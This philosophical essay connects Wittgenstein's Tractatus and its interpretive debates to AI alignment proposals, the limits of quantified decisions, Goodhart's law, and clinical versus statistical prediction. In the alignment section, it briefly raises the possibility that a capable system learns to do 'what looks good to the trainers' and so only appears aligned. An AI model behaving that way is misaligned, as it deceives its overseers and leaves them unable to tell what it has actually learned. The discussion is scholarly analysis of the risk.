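Proposals for making AI safer have drawn on both of Wittgenstein's books, with opposite results. The "Tractarian filter", an idea from online discussions of AI safety, would block a model's nonsensical sentences before anything checks whether they are true. It would assign each name a sort, such as *person* or *number*, and each predicate a list of the sorts it accepts. A sentence F(a₁, …, aₙ) passes only if each name's sort matches the entry for its place on F's list. The filter would therefore allow "Seven is prime" but block "Seven is asleep". The proposal's own example of a sentence to block is "The Absolute prefers symmetry."

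Checks like this take little effort and work well in narrow areas. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program produced figures in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds. A checker that treated units as sorts could have caught the mismatch.

In ordinary language, the filter would stop the wrong sentences. It would pass "This dose is safe for a child" even if the dose would kill the child, because the sentence is well formed. It would also pass "The valve is open and the valve is not open", which is well formed too, although the proposal is meant to keep contradictions out. But it would block "It is wrong to poison people", because the *Tractatus* holds that there can be no ethical propositions, and a safety measure should be especially careful to keep that sentence.

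The filter also needs a complete catalogue of the sorts of things there are. Ryle describes a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. He calls this a *category-mistake*, because the University is the way these things are organised and not another building. Suppose the catalogue lists a university as an organisation and not as a place. The filter then blocks the sensible sentence "The university is next to the station." If the catalogue lists it only as a place, the filter blocks "The university appointed her." If the catalogue lists it as both, the filter allows the visitor's question. We can see that the question is confused only if we know what the visitor has just been shown, which brings back Dreyfus's problem of context.

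Wittgenstein would have been hard to cite in support of the proposal anyway, because its catalogue consists of statements like "Seven is a number", the kind he had objected to in Russell's theory of types.

Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, start from Wittgenstein's later view that a rule does not determine how it should be applied. *Alignment* here means getting an AI system to do what people expect of it. They argue that people mostly follow instructions in the same way because they share psychological traits, social groups and a culture. A machine told to store as many oranges as possible may squash them. We can add "Don't squash them", or try to list everything else we care about, but the list will never be complete.

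They recommend relying more on practice. A system could watch people carry out instructions in many situations, or try to carry them out itself and get feedback only on whether the result was satisfactory. Either way, it would also receive information about the trainers' psychological, social and cultural backgrounds. Another option is to build different systems for different groups.

This is a better account of how people learn to follow instructions, and it should handle "pen" and "university" far better than a catalogue. It would fail where there is no practice to copy, as Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya recognise. Their example is a timed chess game in which a player knocks over some pieces and puts them back. Until someone has ruled on whether that time counts, players can't work out the answer from past games.

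A more worrying failure could occur in familiar situations. "Do what the trainers want" and "Do what looks good to the trainers" give the same results whenever the trainers can see everything that matters. The trainers cannot tell from their verdicts which rule a system has learned, and Cheng warns that a capable system may learn only to appear aligned. Information about people's backgrounds may also reveal that groups disagree without settling whom the system should follow. In a worldwide survey about unavoidable accidents with self-driving cars, people in different countries had different preferences about whom to spare, but the car still has to act in one way or another.

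Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya judge alignment by what a system does. Fenoglio thinks this leaves out the people who answer for the results. In Fenoglio's view, people decide whether a model's output is correct and they alone are accountable for it, so alignment means designing constraints within human institutions. The point about accountability is persuasive, since a court can fine a company but not a language model. The view is less persuasive about correctness, because a model's recommendation of a lethal dose would be wrong even if every doctor in the hospital accepted it.

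The articulation experiment gives some evidence about learning from feedback. Spangher and colleagues compared seven raw language models with versions that had gone through *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Post-training raised the agreement score by about 0.035 for concepts in the two more successful groups. For the 65 difficult concepts, the score rose by 0.008, which may not be a real gain. Ordinary post-training seems to help least with concepts that depend most on social background.

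But ordinary post-training does not normally follow Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya's recommendation to tell a model who gave each verdict. Spangher and colleagues suggest that some labels may depend on a point of view that the instruction never mentions, though they have not tested this. For example, whether a joke about hospitals is an in-joke may depend on whether a nurse or a patient is judging. Adding "as a nurse would judge it" to the instruction would test this. If the models then agreed, the missing knowledge could be put into words, and nobody had thought to include it.

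## Whether the Tractatus points to something unsayable: readings from 1959 to today

People often quote proposition 7 to support the claim that a particular skill cannot be put into words. But the remark just before it, 6.54, makes it doubtful whether the book can support any claim. Wittgenstein writes there that a reader who understands him will finally recognise his propositions as nonsensical. They are a ladder that the reader must climb and then throw away to "see the world aright". Yet in the preface he calls the truth of his thoughts "unassailable and definitive".

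If the Tractatus contains a theory of meaning that classes its own sentences as nonsense, the theory can't be true, because if it were, its sentences would be nonsense, and nonsense isn't true. Without the theory, we also lose our reason for accepting the book's limit on what can be said, so sentences about, say, the number of objects may have meaning after all.

Max Black, who published a commentary on the *Tractatus* in 1964, tried to defend its sentences by treating them like tautologies, which say nothing but show something. Hacker objects that Wittgenstein calls tautologies senseless (*sinnlos*) but still part of the symbolism, whereas he calls his own sentences nonsensical (*unsinnig*) and never says that nonsense shows anything.

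### Truths that nobody can state

On the *ineffabilist* reading, there are truths that no sentence can state, and Wittgenstein deliberately wrote nonsense to make his readers see them. *The Resolute Reading and Its Critics* (Bronzo, 2012), a survey of the debate, reports that critics of this reading trace it to an introduction to the *Tractatus* that Wittgenstein's pupil Elizabeth Anscombe published in 1959. Hacker became its best-known defender. *Tractarian Nonsense and Literary Language* (2025) recounts that in a 1986 book he distinguished the "illuminating" nonsense of the *Tractatus* from misleading nonsense.

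The text offers good evidence for this. Wittgenstein writes at 6.522, "There are, indeed, things that cannot be put into words", and adds that they make themselves manifest. At 4.115 he writes that philosophy will signify what cannot be said, by clearly presenting what can be said. The surrounding remarks on the task of philosophy are plainly serious, so Hacker finds it hard to believe that Wittgenstein suddenly turned ironic there.

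The American philosopher Cora Diamond rejected this reading in her essay "Throwing Away the Ladder" (1988). She thought that a reader who gives up the sentences but holds on to unsayable features of reality is "chickening out", pretending to throw the ladder away while still standing on it. James Conant developed the alternative with her, and it became known as the *resolute* reading. Conant and Diamond (2004), in *On Reading the Tractatus Resolutely*, give two features that define it:

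- The sentences that Wittgenstein calls nonsensical do not convey insights that nobody can state.
- Readers do not need a theory of meaning from the book to recognise that these sentences are nonsensical.

Wittgenstein says at 4.112 that philosophy is an activity and not a body of doctrine. Resolute readers take this literally. They hold that the Tractatus contains no theory, and therefore none that undermines itself. In their view, the reader at first seems to understand the sentences, then thinks them through and discovers that some of the words never had a definite meaning.

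Roger White complained that this turns the book into a wild goose chase. Conant and Silver Bronzo reply, in a chapter of Glock and Hyman's *A Companion to Wittgenstein* (2017), that a resolute reader can still learn from the book to see more clearly what people do with words when they succeed in making sense, and how they fall short when they don't.

### "A is an object"

The two readings go with different accounts of nonsense, which we can compare using the sentence "A is an object", where "A" is a name.

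On the *substantial* conception, the words have meanings, but their meanings do not fit together. "Object" expresses a formal concept, so someone who puts it where a word like "book" belongs breaks the rules of logical grammar. The result says nothing, but we can tell what its author was trying to say, because every sentence in which "A" works as a name shows it.

On the *austere* conception, a sentence is nonsense only because nobody has given a meaning to one of its words. Wittgenstein's example is "Socrates is identical", which fails because "identical" has no meaning as an adjective on its own (5.4733). "A is an object" and "A is a frabble" have the same fault. We can give "A is an object" a meaning in several ways. If an object is something you can pick up, the sentence is true of a stone and false of a shadow. If we mean that the sign "A" is a name, the sentence is a remark about a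 sign. A philosopher who rejects all such meanings and insists on a deeper one has not yet told us what it is.

The austere conception also threatens the premise that a proposition must be able to be false, on which Wittgenstein's limit seemed to rest. Conant and Diamond object that a row of signs neither meets nor fails this requirement. Their example is "Propositions are truth-functions of elementary propositions". If "propositions" means truth-functions of elementary propositions, the sentence is an empty tautology. If it means everything that looks like a proposition, the sentence is an ordinary claim, and probably false. Anyone who wants neither reading has to give the word a third use, and until they do, there is nothing to test against the requirement.

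Hacker accepts much of this. He agrees that "A is an object" is nonsense in the same sense as "A is a frabble", because there are no different kinds of nonsense. He compares the rules of logical grammar to the law of contract, where people who ignore the rules for making a contract have made no contract at all, rather than a forbidden kind. For him, the remaining difference is that "A is an object", unlike "A is a frabble", is an attempt to say what can only be shown. So the dispute is largely about whether there is anything it could be an attempt to say.

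### How would anyone grasp such a truth?

Conant and Diamond ask how a meaningless sentence could convey one particular insight. Readers are supposed to get one insight from "A is an object" and another from "1 is a number". If the choice of words matters, different readers must have some shared way of getting from the words to the insight. But a rule that takes readers from words to a definite content is a way of reading the words, and words that can be read this way have a meaning. If the choice doesn't matter, Wittgenstein could have used any other nonsense instead. The same difficulty affects the book's arguments, since a conclusion can follow only from premises that mean something.

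Ineffabilists cannot easily reply that we can think what we cannot say, because Wittgenstein had ruled this out in his letter to Russell.

Hacker says that we grasp some unsayable things by looking. We can see that dark blue is darker than light blue, and a truth table lets us see that "p or not p" is a tautology. His account is clear, but it works best for cases where most people would say they can also state what they see. It does not answer Ramsey's objection that if we learn that something is so, we can say what we have learned.

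His other answer is that Wittgenstein's doctrine is incoherent. He argues that an interpreter has to explain why Wittgenstein thought what he did, but does not have to make good sense of it. He recalls Wittgenstein's remark to Anscombe that the *Tractatus* is like a clock that doesn't tell the right time. This is a fair defence of the ineffabilist reading as history, but the reading's best-known defender does not accept the doctrine himself, so anyone who wants to use the doctrine still needs an argument for it.

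### Letters, lectures and notebooks

The historical evidence is harder for resolute readers to explain. Besides the letters of 1917 and 1919, Hacker cites Russell, who spent a week going through the book with Wittgenstein in The Hague in 1919, and Ramsey, who spent two weeks on it with him in Austria in 1923, at five hours a day. Both came away thinking that Wittgenstein believed that some things show themselves but cannot be said.

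In lectures between 1930 and 1932, Wittgenstein still told students that we cannot say what is essential to the world, because whatever we say could be otherwise. When he later criticised the *Tractatus*, he described its claims as things he used to believe. He left about 20,000 pages of papers, and Hacker finds no trace in them of a plan to cure readers by leading them through nonsense.

He also accuses resolute readers of picking and choosing. They take their account of nonsense from 5.473 and 5.4733, which themselves use formal concepts such as "proposition", and Wittgenstein did not exempt those remarks from 6.54.

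Bronzo collects the replies. Conant and Michael Kremer say that 6.54 does not apply to a fixed list of remarks. On their reading, a remark survives if a reader who has finished the book can still find a definite sense in it. Kremer also interprets what shows itself as know-how, in Ryle's sense, so that Wittgenstein could talk of showing without believing in truths that can't be stated.

To account for Wittgenstein's later self-criticism, Conant and Diamond distinguish the metaphysics he put into the book for readers to throw away from the metaphysics he held without noticing. The second kind includes the assumption that one perfectly clear notation could resolve every philosophical confusion. Other resolute readers, including Juliet Floyd, think he wanted readers to throw away that assumption too.

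The idea that Wittgenstein held a metaphysics without noticing it explains some of his later remarks well, such as his complaint that he had been dogmatic. It doesn't explain his notebooks of 1929 and 1930, where he had no reader to cure and still wrote that language cannot express what belongs to the essence of the world.

Some evidence suggests that Wittgenstein did not believe in the unsayable. In *Wittgenstein's True Thoughts*, Lugg cites a letter of April 1922 in which Wittgenstein said that "Philosophical Logic" would not do as a title unless one says that the whole book is nonsense. In a later lecture, he said that nonsense which seems to make sense differs from other nonsense only in "the jingle of the words". But the letter may have been a joke, and he gave the lecture after he had begun to change his mind. On balance, he probably did believe in the unsayable when he wrote the book.

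Lugg thinks the central remarks are truisms. Frege complained in 1919 that "what is the case" and "fact" seemed to mean the same, so the book's opening told him nothing. Lugg accepts this as an accurate description of the remarks but not as a criticism. On his reading, they express true thoughts and become nonsense only when someone asserts them as if they were information. This fits the preface, where Wittgenstein says the book shows how little has been done when its problems are solved. But Lugg has to use "tautology" more broadly than Wittgenstein defines it in the *Tractatus*.

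### Climbing on nonsense

Resolute readers also have to explain how nonsensical sentences can serve as a ladder. Diamond's example of plain nonsense is "piggly wiggle tiggle", and nobody learns anything by thinking that through. McManus, in *Austerity, Psychology, and the Intelligibility of Nonsense* (2014), takes this worry seriously although he counts himself a resolute reader.

The usual reply is that philosophical nonsense differs from gibberish in its psychological effect, not in its logic. McManus finds this inadequate because some people can follow the *Tractatus* and others can't, and those who can are able to tell a right step from a wrong one. If the sentences merely caused images and feelings, they would affect us as a blow on the head does, and no step would be right or wrong. Diamond suggests that we enter into the nonsense in imagination, as if we took it for sense, but McManus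 thinks this needs more explanation than she or anyone else has given.

McManus turns to Lewis Carroll for his own answer. Alice tells the White King that she can see nobody on the road, and the King envies her eyesight. Later a messenger tells the King that nobody walks much faster than he does. The King answers that this can't be so, or else Nobody would have arrived first. His reasoning is nonsense, but his conclusion would follow if "Nobody" were a name, and you have to see this to get the joke. McManus thinks that philosophical nonsense also confuses two uses of a word. We can follow it by shifting from one use to the other, and we reach the top of the ladder when we notice that we have been doing so.

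This is a convincing account of how people can reason their way through nonsense. It also makes the charge of nonsense easier to check, since anyone who calls a sentence nonsense should be able to name the uses it confuses. We can do this for "A is an object", because "object" may mean a thing you can pick up or the x of logical notation. It is less clear what "Lying is wrong" confuses. Wittgenstein's lecture on ethics suggests the relative and absolute uses of "wrong", but people who condemn a lie don't seem to be sliding from one to the other.

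McManus admits that his account blurs the line between resolute and other readings. If readers follow something like arguments in the book, they still need much of what older commentators wrote about those arguments.

### Unsayable understanding and true contradictions

In his half of Moore and Sullivan's *Ineffability and Nonsense* (2003), A. W. Moore suggests that the nonsense in the *Tractatus* is supposed to convey an ineffable *understanding*, not an ineffable truth. In *Ineffability and Religion* he argues that some states of knowledge are ineffable but no truths are. He adds that people who try and fail to put such knowledge into words often end up with religious language.

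A person's understanding of a sentence like "Anna loves Ben" is neither true nor false, so no sentence could state it. Moore can therefore accept Ramsey's point that what we can't say we can't say, and still hold that readers gain something they can't put into words.

Moore's idea is interesting only if attempts to express the knowledge he has in mind fail where attempts to express other knowledge succeed. It isn't enough that this knowledge isn't a sentence, because a headache isn't one either, and nobody finds that mysterious. The best candidate may be the understanding that every explanation relies on, like the ability to follow a rule without interpreting it. Kremer's idea of know-how is close to this. Bronzo reports that Peter Sullivan, who wrote the other half of *Ineffability and Nonsense*, approved of Kremer's idea but thought it might leave little difference between resolute readers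 and the best ineffabilists.

Graham Priest, a logician who believes that some contradictions are true, takes the puzzle of 6.54 at face value. In *Speaking of the Ineffable, East and West*, Priest (2015) finds the same pattern in Wittgenstein, Martin Heidegger and Mahāyāna Buddhism: a philosopher argues that nobody can speak about certain things, and speaks about them in giving the reasons. The Buddhist principle of the *catuṣkoṭi* allows a claim to be true, false, both or neither. Priest uses it to accept both that nobody can speak about such things and that people do, which requires a logic that tolerates contradictions.

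Daily Philosophy's *Ineffable Understanding* calls this move desperate and unnecessary, and adds that accepting the contradiction would not solve the problem. A resolute reader would deny that there is any contradiction, because nonsense doesn't contradict anything. A simpler response is to reject Wittgenstein's argument, as we normally do when somebody does what they have just argued nobody can do. We can reject its premise that whatever we say might have been false. Priest would have to defend that premise, or find another reason for saying "nobody can", before we had to accept the contradiction.

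### Citing proposition 7 against formal methods

Suppose an experienced doctor says that no set of rules could state how she recognises a seriously ill child, and quotes proposition 7 in support.

If the ineffabilists have read the *Tractatus* correctly, and if Wittgenstein was right, some real things cannot be stated, such as the form that sentences share with facts, or the value of life. A doctor's recognising an illness, however, is an event in the world, so by the book's standards a proposition can describe it. "The child is in pain" can also be true or false. Wittgenstein comes closest to the doctor's case at 4.002, where he says that the unspoken conventions behind everyday language are "enormously complicated", but somebody may still be able to write them down.

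On this reading, anything that cannot be stated cannot be stated in any language. The doctor could no more put it into English than a programmer could put it into code, so proposition 7 gives her no reason to prefer a description in her own words to a set of formal rules. She would have a better case if she meant that no rule states why the child's life matters, because Wittgenstein did place value among the things nobody can say. Even then, she would have to accept that no sentence states it either, and that Wittgenstein argued for this less well than he argued about logic.

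If Priest is right, people can speak about what nobody can speak about, and proposition 7 is poor advice. Moore's view is closest to what the doctor wants, because it concerns understanding. But she would still have to show that her understanding is ineffable, and not just something she and her colleagues have never tried hard to describe.

On the resolute reading, proposition 7 gives her no support. Conant describes the silence at the end of the book as one in which there is nothing left to say. The resolute method may still help her, because it has us ask what she means and suggest possible answers. She may mean, for example, that nobody has written the rules yet, or that no algorithm could match her judgement. She can defend either claim with evidence, without appealing to Wittgenstein. If she rejects every suggestion and says she meant something deeper, she is in the same position as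 the philosopher who insists that A is an object.

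## What decisions made by numbers leave out, 1954 to 2026

A doctor may recognise that a child is seriously ill without being able to state a rule for it, but still have to fill in a form. A program that uses only the form may then decide which patients get extra help. Critics can object to such decisions without claiming that anything is unsayable. They argue that a program uses only what somebody has recorded, and that the people who rely on it come to treat everything else as unimportant or even unreal.

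The part about programs is true and easy to prove. Let r(x) be what the form records about patient x, and let f be the rule that turns a record into a decision. If patients x and y have the same record, then r(x) = r(y), so f(r(x)) = f(r(y)) whatever f is, and even a better program must give them the same decision. An unrecorded difference can affect the decision only by changing something the form does record, as when worried parents phone more often and the form counts phone calls. But this limit applies to one particular form, and adding a question may remove it.

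No theorem establishes the part about people. Daniel Yankelovich, an American opinion researcher, described how it happens in a 1971 speech to sales executives in New York. He called the mistake the *McNamara fallacy*, after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, and divided it into four steps:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich thought this was fine as far as it went.
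2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. He called this "artificial and misleading".
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. He called this "blindness".
4. Say that what is hard to measure does not exist. He called this "suicide".

In an often repeated story from early 1962, McNamara was listing figures to track the war in Vietnam when Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, told him the list lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, and McNamara erased it with a sarcastic remark about measuring it. Yankelovich blamed this way of thinking for the American failure in Vietnam, but the story is far from enough to establish that.

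Leaving a harm out of a calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero, and people can easily do this without noticing. Suppose a city values the time a new overpass would save at 12 million dollars and expects to pay 10 million for it. The tally favours building by 2 million, but it omits the noise and the wall that would divide a neighbourhood. Nobody has defended valuing these at zero. The council can take them into account without an exact figure. If 20,000 people live nearby, it can ask whether the overpass would harm them by more than 100 dollars each on average, since that would outweigh the 2 million surplus.

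### Why institutions want numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often turn to numbers because their own position is weak. He described quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Officials who aren't trusted enough to rely on their own judgement need a procedure that their opponents can check. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, refined its cost-benefit analysis while railways, power companies and rival agencies were contesting its projects.

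People have good reasons to distrust officials who decide by judgement alone. An honest committee that gives money to the best artists may look to outsiders exactly like a corrupt one that gives it to friends.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described the simplified maps governments make of land and people in order to tax and manage them. In one of his examples, German scientific forestry, officials who cared about timber recorded a forest as a quantity of wood, and foresters then replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of one species. The first crop grew well but later ones did worse, because the trees had depended on soil, undergrowth and insects that the officials had not recorded.

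Scott's officials had the power to remake the forest to fit their tables. This makes an omission much more dangerous than in Wittgenstein's example, where the net doesn't change the spots beneath it. But Scott picked his cases because they had failed, and governments also need simplified records to run a vaccination campaign.

### Data that can travel

In *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues directly that such omissions are no accident. Nguyen once asked a researcher how a team building a system to make "good art" had defined that term. The team was using Netflix data on hours watched. When Nguyen objected, the researchers offered to use any large dataset with a better definition, but Nguyen thinks there will probably never be one.

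The argument starts from institutions' need for records that many people can collect, strangers can understand, and a central office can add up. Strangers share little background, so the records have to leave out anything that takes shared background to judge or understand. Nguyen's students get written comments as well as a letter grade. The comments can take account of what a student was attempting and what the two of them have discussed for months. The grade can't, but a law school can average it with other grades. If there are thirteen possible grades, each carries at most log₂ 13, or about 3.7, bits of information.

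Porter's book gives an older example, the "hide", a measure of land equal to the amount that would support a family. Assessing a hide therefore meant knowing the soil, the fish and the deer. An acre is the same size everywhere, and a distant official can check it without knowing any of this.

Categories also leave things out. The International Classification of Diseases has separate codes for falls from playground equipment, chairs, wheelchairs, beds and commodes, but only two for falls in the natural world, one for cliffs and one for everything else, including haystacks and trees. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, whose study Nguyen draws on, conclude that the classification's makers were more interested in urban accidents than rural ones.

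Stephen Downes, who writes about education, objects that the trade-off holds only if "data" means information aggregated from many people in many contexts. Records about one person in one situation can keep their context. A patient's pain diary, for instance, may record what the patient was doing each time the pain came. The objection is fair, and it means that context is lost when records are combined but need not be lost when they are made.

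Since Nguyen wrote that a pile of written comments does not aggregate, language models have become able to summarize what thousands of comments have in common. This makes comments far more useful to a dean, but the summary must still leave out most of their content, and it is not based on direct observation of the class.

### Cost in place of need

American hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital to examine one such algorithm. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

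Black patients at that threshold had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted what a patient would cost, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Across the whole sample, White patients averaged $7,540 a year in costs and 1.2 active illnesses, while Black patients averaged $8,442 and 1.9, or roughly $6,300 per illness for White patients and $4,400 for Black patients. This comparison is crude because some illnesses cost more to treat than others, but it is consistent with lower spending on equally ill Black patients. Black patients also made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits, as we would expect if they had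 trouble getting routine care.

This case supports the criticism of decisions made by numbers, because a convenient record of money was used in place of need. But illness could be measured, and the hospital had already recorded it in diagnoses and laboratory results, which the researchers used to find the gap. They also needed the hospital's racial categories, however crude. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a response in Issues in Science and Technology that mostly agrees with Nguyen, argues more generally that some social categorization is necessary.

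Obermeyer still saw a role for algorithms in health care. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that his team was working with the developer on a solution, and quotes him as saying, "We can't manage millions of health care variables using humans alone". Counting diagnoses would be better than counting dollars, but it would still miss undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people who see doctors less often.

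### When the measure becomes a target

*Goodhart's law* describes what happens when people try to influence a score, which nobody in the hospital case was doing. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The law is now usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the psychologist Donald Campbell with noting the problem independently before Goodhart, and adds that some forms of it are unavoidable.

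Suppose a hospital counts the patients who wait more than four hours in its emergency department. The count is a good guide to crowding while nothing depends on it. Once managers' bonuses depend on it, staff can lower the count by treating people sooner, or by moving them into a corridor and reclassifying the corridor as a ward. The count is then less informative, because it can fall without patients being treated any sooner.

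Suppose a school's test score is the sum of its quality and its luck, which are independent and have equal bell-shaped spreads. Schools that score 20 points above average are then, on average, only 10 points above average in quality, so a city that rewards the highest scores will reward a good deal of luck, even if no teacher cheats.

A measure may also be wrong before anyone reacts to it. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the US State Department, whose reports used convictions to judge countries' efforts against sex trafficking. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing even if it reported its convictions honestly.

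The charity rankings that Nguyen describes can fail in both ways. For years Charity Navigator, which advises donors, ranked charities largely by how little they spent on overhead. Handing out water purifiers counted as work for the cause, but hiring an expert on waterborne bacteria counted as overhead, so the ranking left out the expert's usefulness from the start. Goodhart's law would also apply if a charity dismissed its expert to move up the ranking.

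Nguyen describes a further danger, which he calls *value capture*. It happens when, for example, an academic forgets that citations are not the point of research and comes to want them instead of understanding. An academic may pad a citation count without forgetting this. In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why points make games enjoyable but can spoil work. Part of the answer is that players take up a game's goal for an evening and then drop it, while professionals are measured by a metric throughout their careers.

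Most of the evidence on how common this is consists of examples. In a preface to *The Tyranny of Metrics*, the historian Jerry Muller reports that readers in many professions told him the situation was worse than he had described, but readers who write to him are not a random sample. Muller says the book is not an attack on measuring performance.

### Two kinds of silence

Yankelovich's last two steps reverse what Wittgenstein told Ficker, that the unwritten part of his work was the important one. Wittgenstein drew his limit partly to protect what lay beyond it. A table of figures normally has no line for what it leaves out, so readers may not notice that anything is missing. Lansdale's x-factor would have been such a line, and even if it had stayed blank, anyone reading the list would have seen the gap.

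However, leaving room for what numbers omit does not ensure that it affects the decision. The database where Nguyen enters grades has a box for notes, but the notes rarely reach the people who make decisions from the averages. An official who appeals to values that nobody can put into words is also hard to hold to account, which is why Porter's officials faced demands for numbers.

What a cost-benefit table omits also differs from what Wittgenstein said we must pass over in silence. He was concerned with what no language can state, but "The traffic keeps my children awake" is a proposition even by the standards of the *Tractatus*, and so is almost everything in Nguyen's examples. Proposition 7 is therefore no reason for residents to keep silent about noise that the table omits.

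### Formulas against experts

Where researchers can check the predictions, experts usually do no better than formulas, and often do worse, though people who distrust formulas often assume the opposite. The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early evidence in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl distinguish *clinical* prediction, in which a person thinks the information over, perhaps with colleagues, from *mechanical* prediction, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the result.

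*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better than clinical prediction in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In about half, neither method had a clear advantage, so an equation would still be the better choice if it cost less to use.

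Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives a lower figure, with experts more accurate in "not more than 5 percent" of the 136 studies. The gap probably comes from different ways of counting and doesn't change the overall finding. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate, but it is not fully independent confirmation because it draws on much the same literature.

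People seem to be good at gathering information but less good at combining it. An equation gives a piece of information the same weight every time, unlike a tired or distracted person, and it can also use human impressions. Grove and Meehl include interviewers' ratings among the data that either a person or an equation may use, so a doctor's feeling that a child is seriously ill could enter an equation as a rating from 1 to 5. Her tacit knowledge would then count even though nobody had put it into rules.

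Meehl also considered facts that no equation includes. If an equation predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the equation. However, experts make such exceptions too often. Suppose an equation is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an expert reverses its answer in 10 of them. Accuracy improves only if the equation was wrong in more than half of those 10. It is wrong in only a fifth of the cases overall, so the expert has to be very good at recognising exceptions.

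This evidence is strong, but every one of these studies needed a recorded outcome, such as a relapse or a college grade, to score the predictions against. The studies can therefore help us choose a prediction method, but not decide what to predict. The hospital's algorithm might have forecast costs better than any doctor and still have sent help to the wrong patients.

These studies also cannot compare the two methods on an outcome that nobody recorded. But a doctor who is regularly wrong about such outcomes has no way to find out, so this limit gives little reason to trust expert judgment.

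### Unmeasured or unmeasurable?

Defenders of numbers can reply that most things called "unmeasurable" just haven't been measured well yet. Some attributes do fail the conditions for a given kind of scale, but this has to be shown, and people who call something intangible rarely show it. Nguyen also dislikes the word "intangible", on the grounds that a good cheese is as tangible as anything.

Medicine offers some support for this reply. *Intravascular oxygen sensors with novel applications for bedside respiratory monitoring* describes how doctors build their understanding of disease around what their instruments can measure, and suggests that new sensors may challenge accepted views. It also credits McNamara with the advice to "find ways to make the important measurable", which is a good answer to the fallacy named after him, whether or not he said it.

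Another example is quality of life, which Nguyen lists among the things that are far harder to measure than deaths. Health economists ask people how many years in full health they would accept in exchange for ten years with a certain condition. Someone who answers "eight" gives life with the condition a value of 0.8. But people who have a condition often value life with it more highly than healthy people who imagine having it. Somebody has to decide whose answers to use, and collecting more measurements will not settle that question.

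Nguyen's argument also largely survives the reply, because it is about what institutions can measure cheaply, on a large scale and with the same result whoever does the measuring. A teacher may be able to tell that a student has become more thoughtful, but a ministry with a million students has no comparable procedure. The law has the same difficulty with adulthood and drunkenness, so it uses an age of 18 and a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, although some people are impaired below that level and others are not impaired above it. Better tests may come, but courts have to decide cases and states have to hold elections in the meantime.

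### A perfect checker that cannot judge value

Mathematics is an unusually clear case, because a program can check whether a formal proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an equation that a short script produced and verified. The equation amounts to 1 + 1 = 2, written with the golden ratio, the gamma function and the Riemann zeta function.

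In their model, some correct statements are valuable, and the existing literature contains only some of the valuable ones. A program called the generator plays an endless game against an opponent. In each round, the opponent reveals a statement from the literature, and the generator produces a new one, which is false, correct but trivial, or valuable. The generator can ask a perfect checker whether any given statement is correct. It is not told which statements are valuable, but it has a list of collections, any of which might be the set of valuable statements.

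Li and colleagues first prove that the checker cannot help choose between two possible collections of valuable statements when the correct statements are the same in both cases, because it gives the same answers in both. They say this proof is easy, and the result is close to an assumption of the model. But the checker does allow a generator to assert every correct statement it has not yet seen, which covers everything valuable and nothing false. Without a checker, no generator can guarantee this for every list of possibilities.

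The main theorem is less obvious, but an example shows how it works. Let whole numbers stand for correct statements, and suppose the valuable ones are either all the even numbers or only 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on. The literature consists of that second set, which fits both possibilities. The remaining even numbers, 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on, are valuable in the first case and trivial in the second, and the generator can never determine which case holds.

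The opponent can reveal the literature in an order that lets the generator reach only about half of it first. Suppose the generator avoids trivia by giving up on the multiples of 4 after finitely many tries. If all the even numbers were in fact valuable, it has covered half of one half of them, or a quarter. If it keeps returning to the multiples of 4 forever, it produces all of them and covers 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. It can limit these returns to rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so even if the multiples of 4 are trivial, they make up just 1,000 of its first million statements.

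In general, if the literature contains a fraction α of what is valuable, the best coverage a generator can guarantee is α/2 with finitely many trivia and 1 − α/2 with infinitely many:

| Share of valuable statements in the literature | Guarantee with finitely many trivia | Guarantee with infinitely many trivia |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 45% | 55% |

The two guarantees differ by 1 − α, the share that the literature leaves out. The trivia can become as rare as we like, as long as they never stop appearing.

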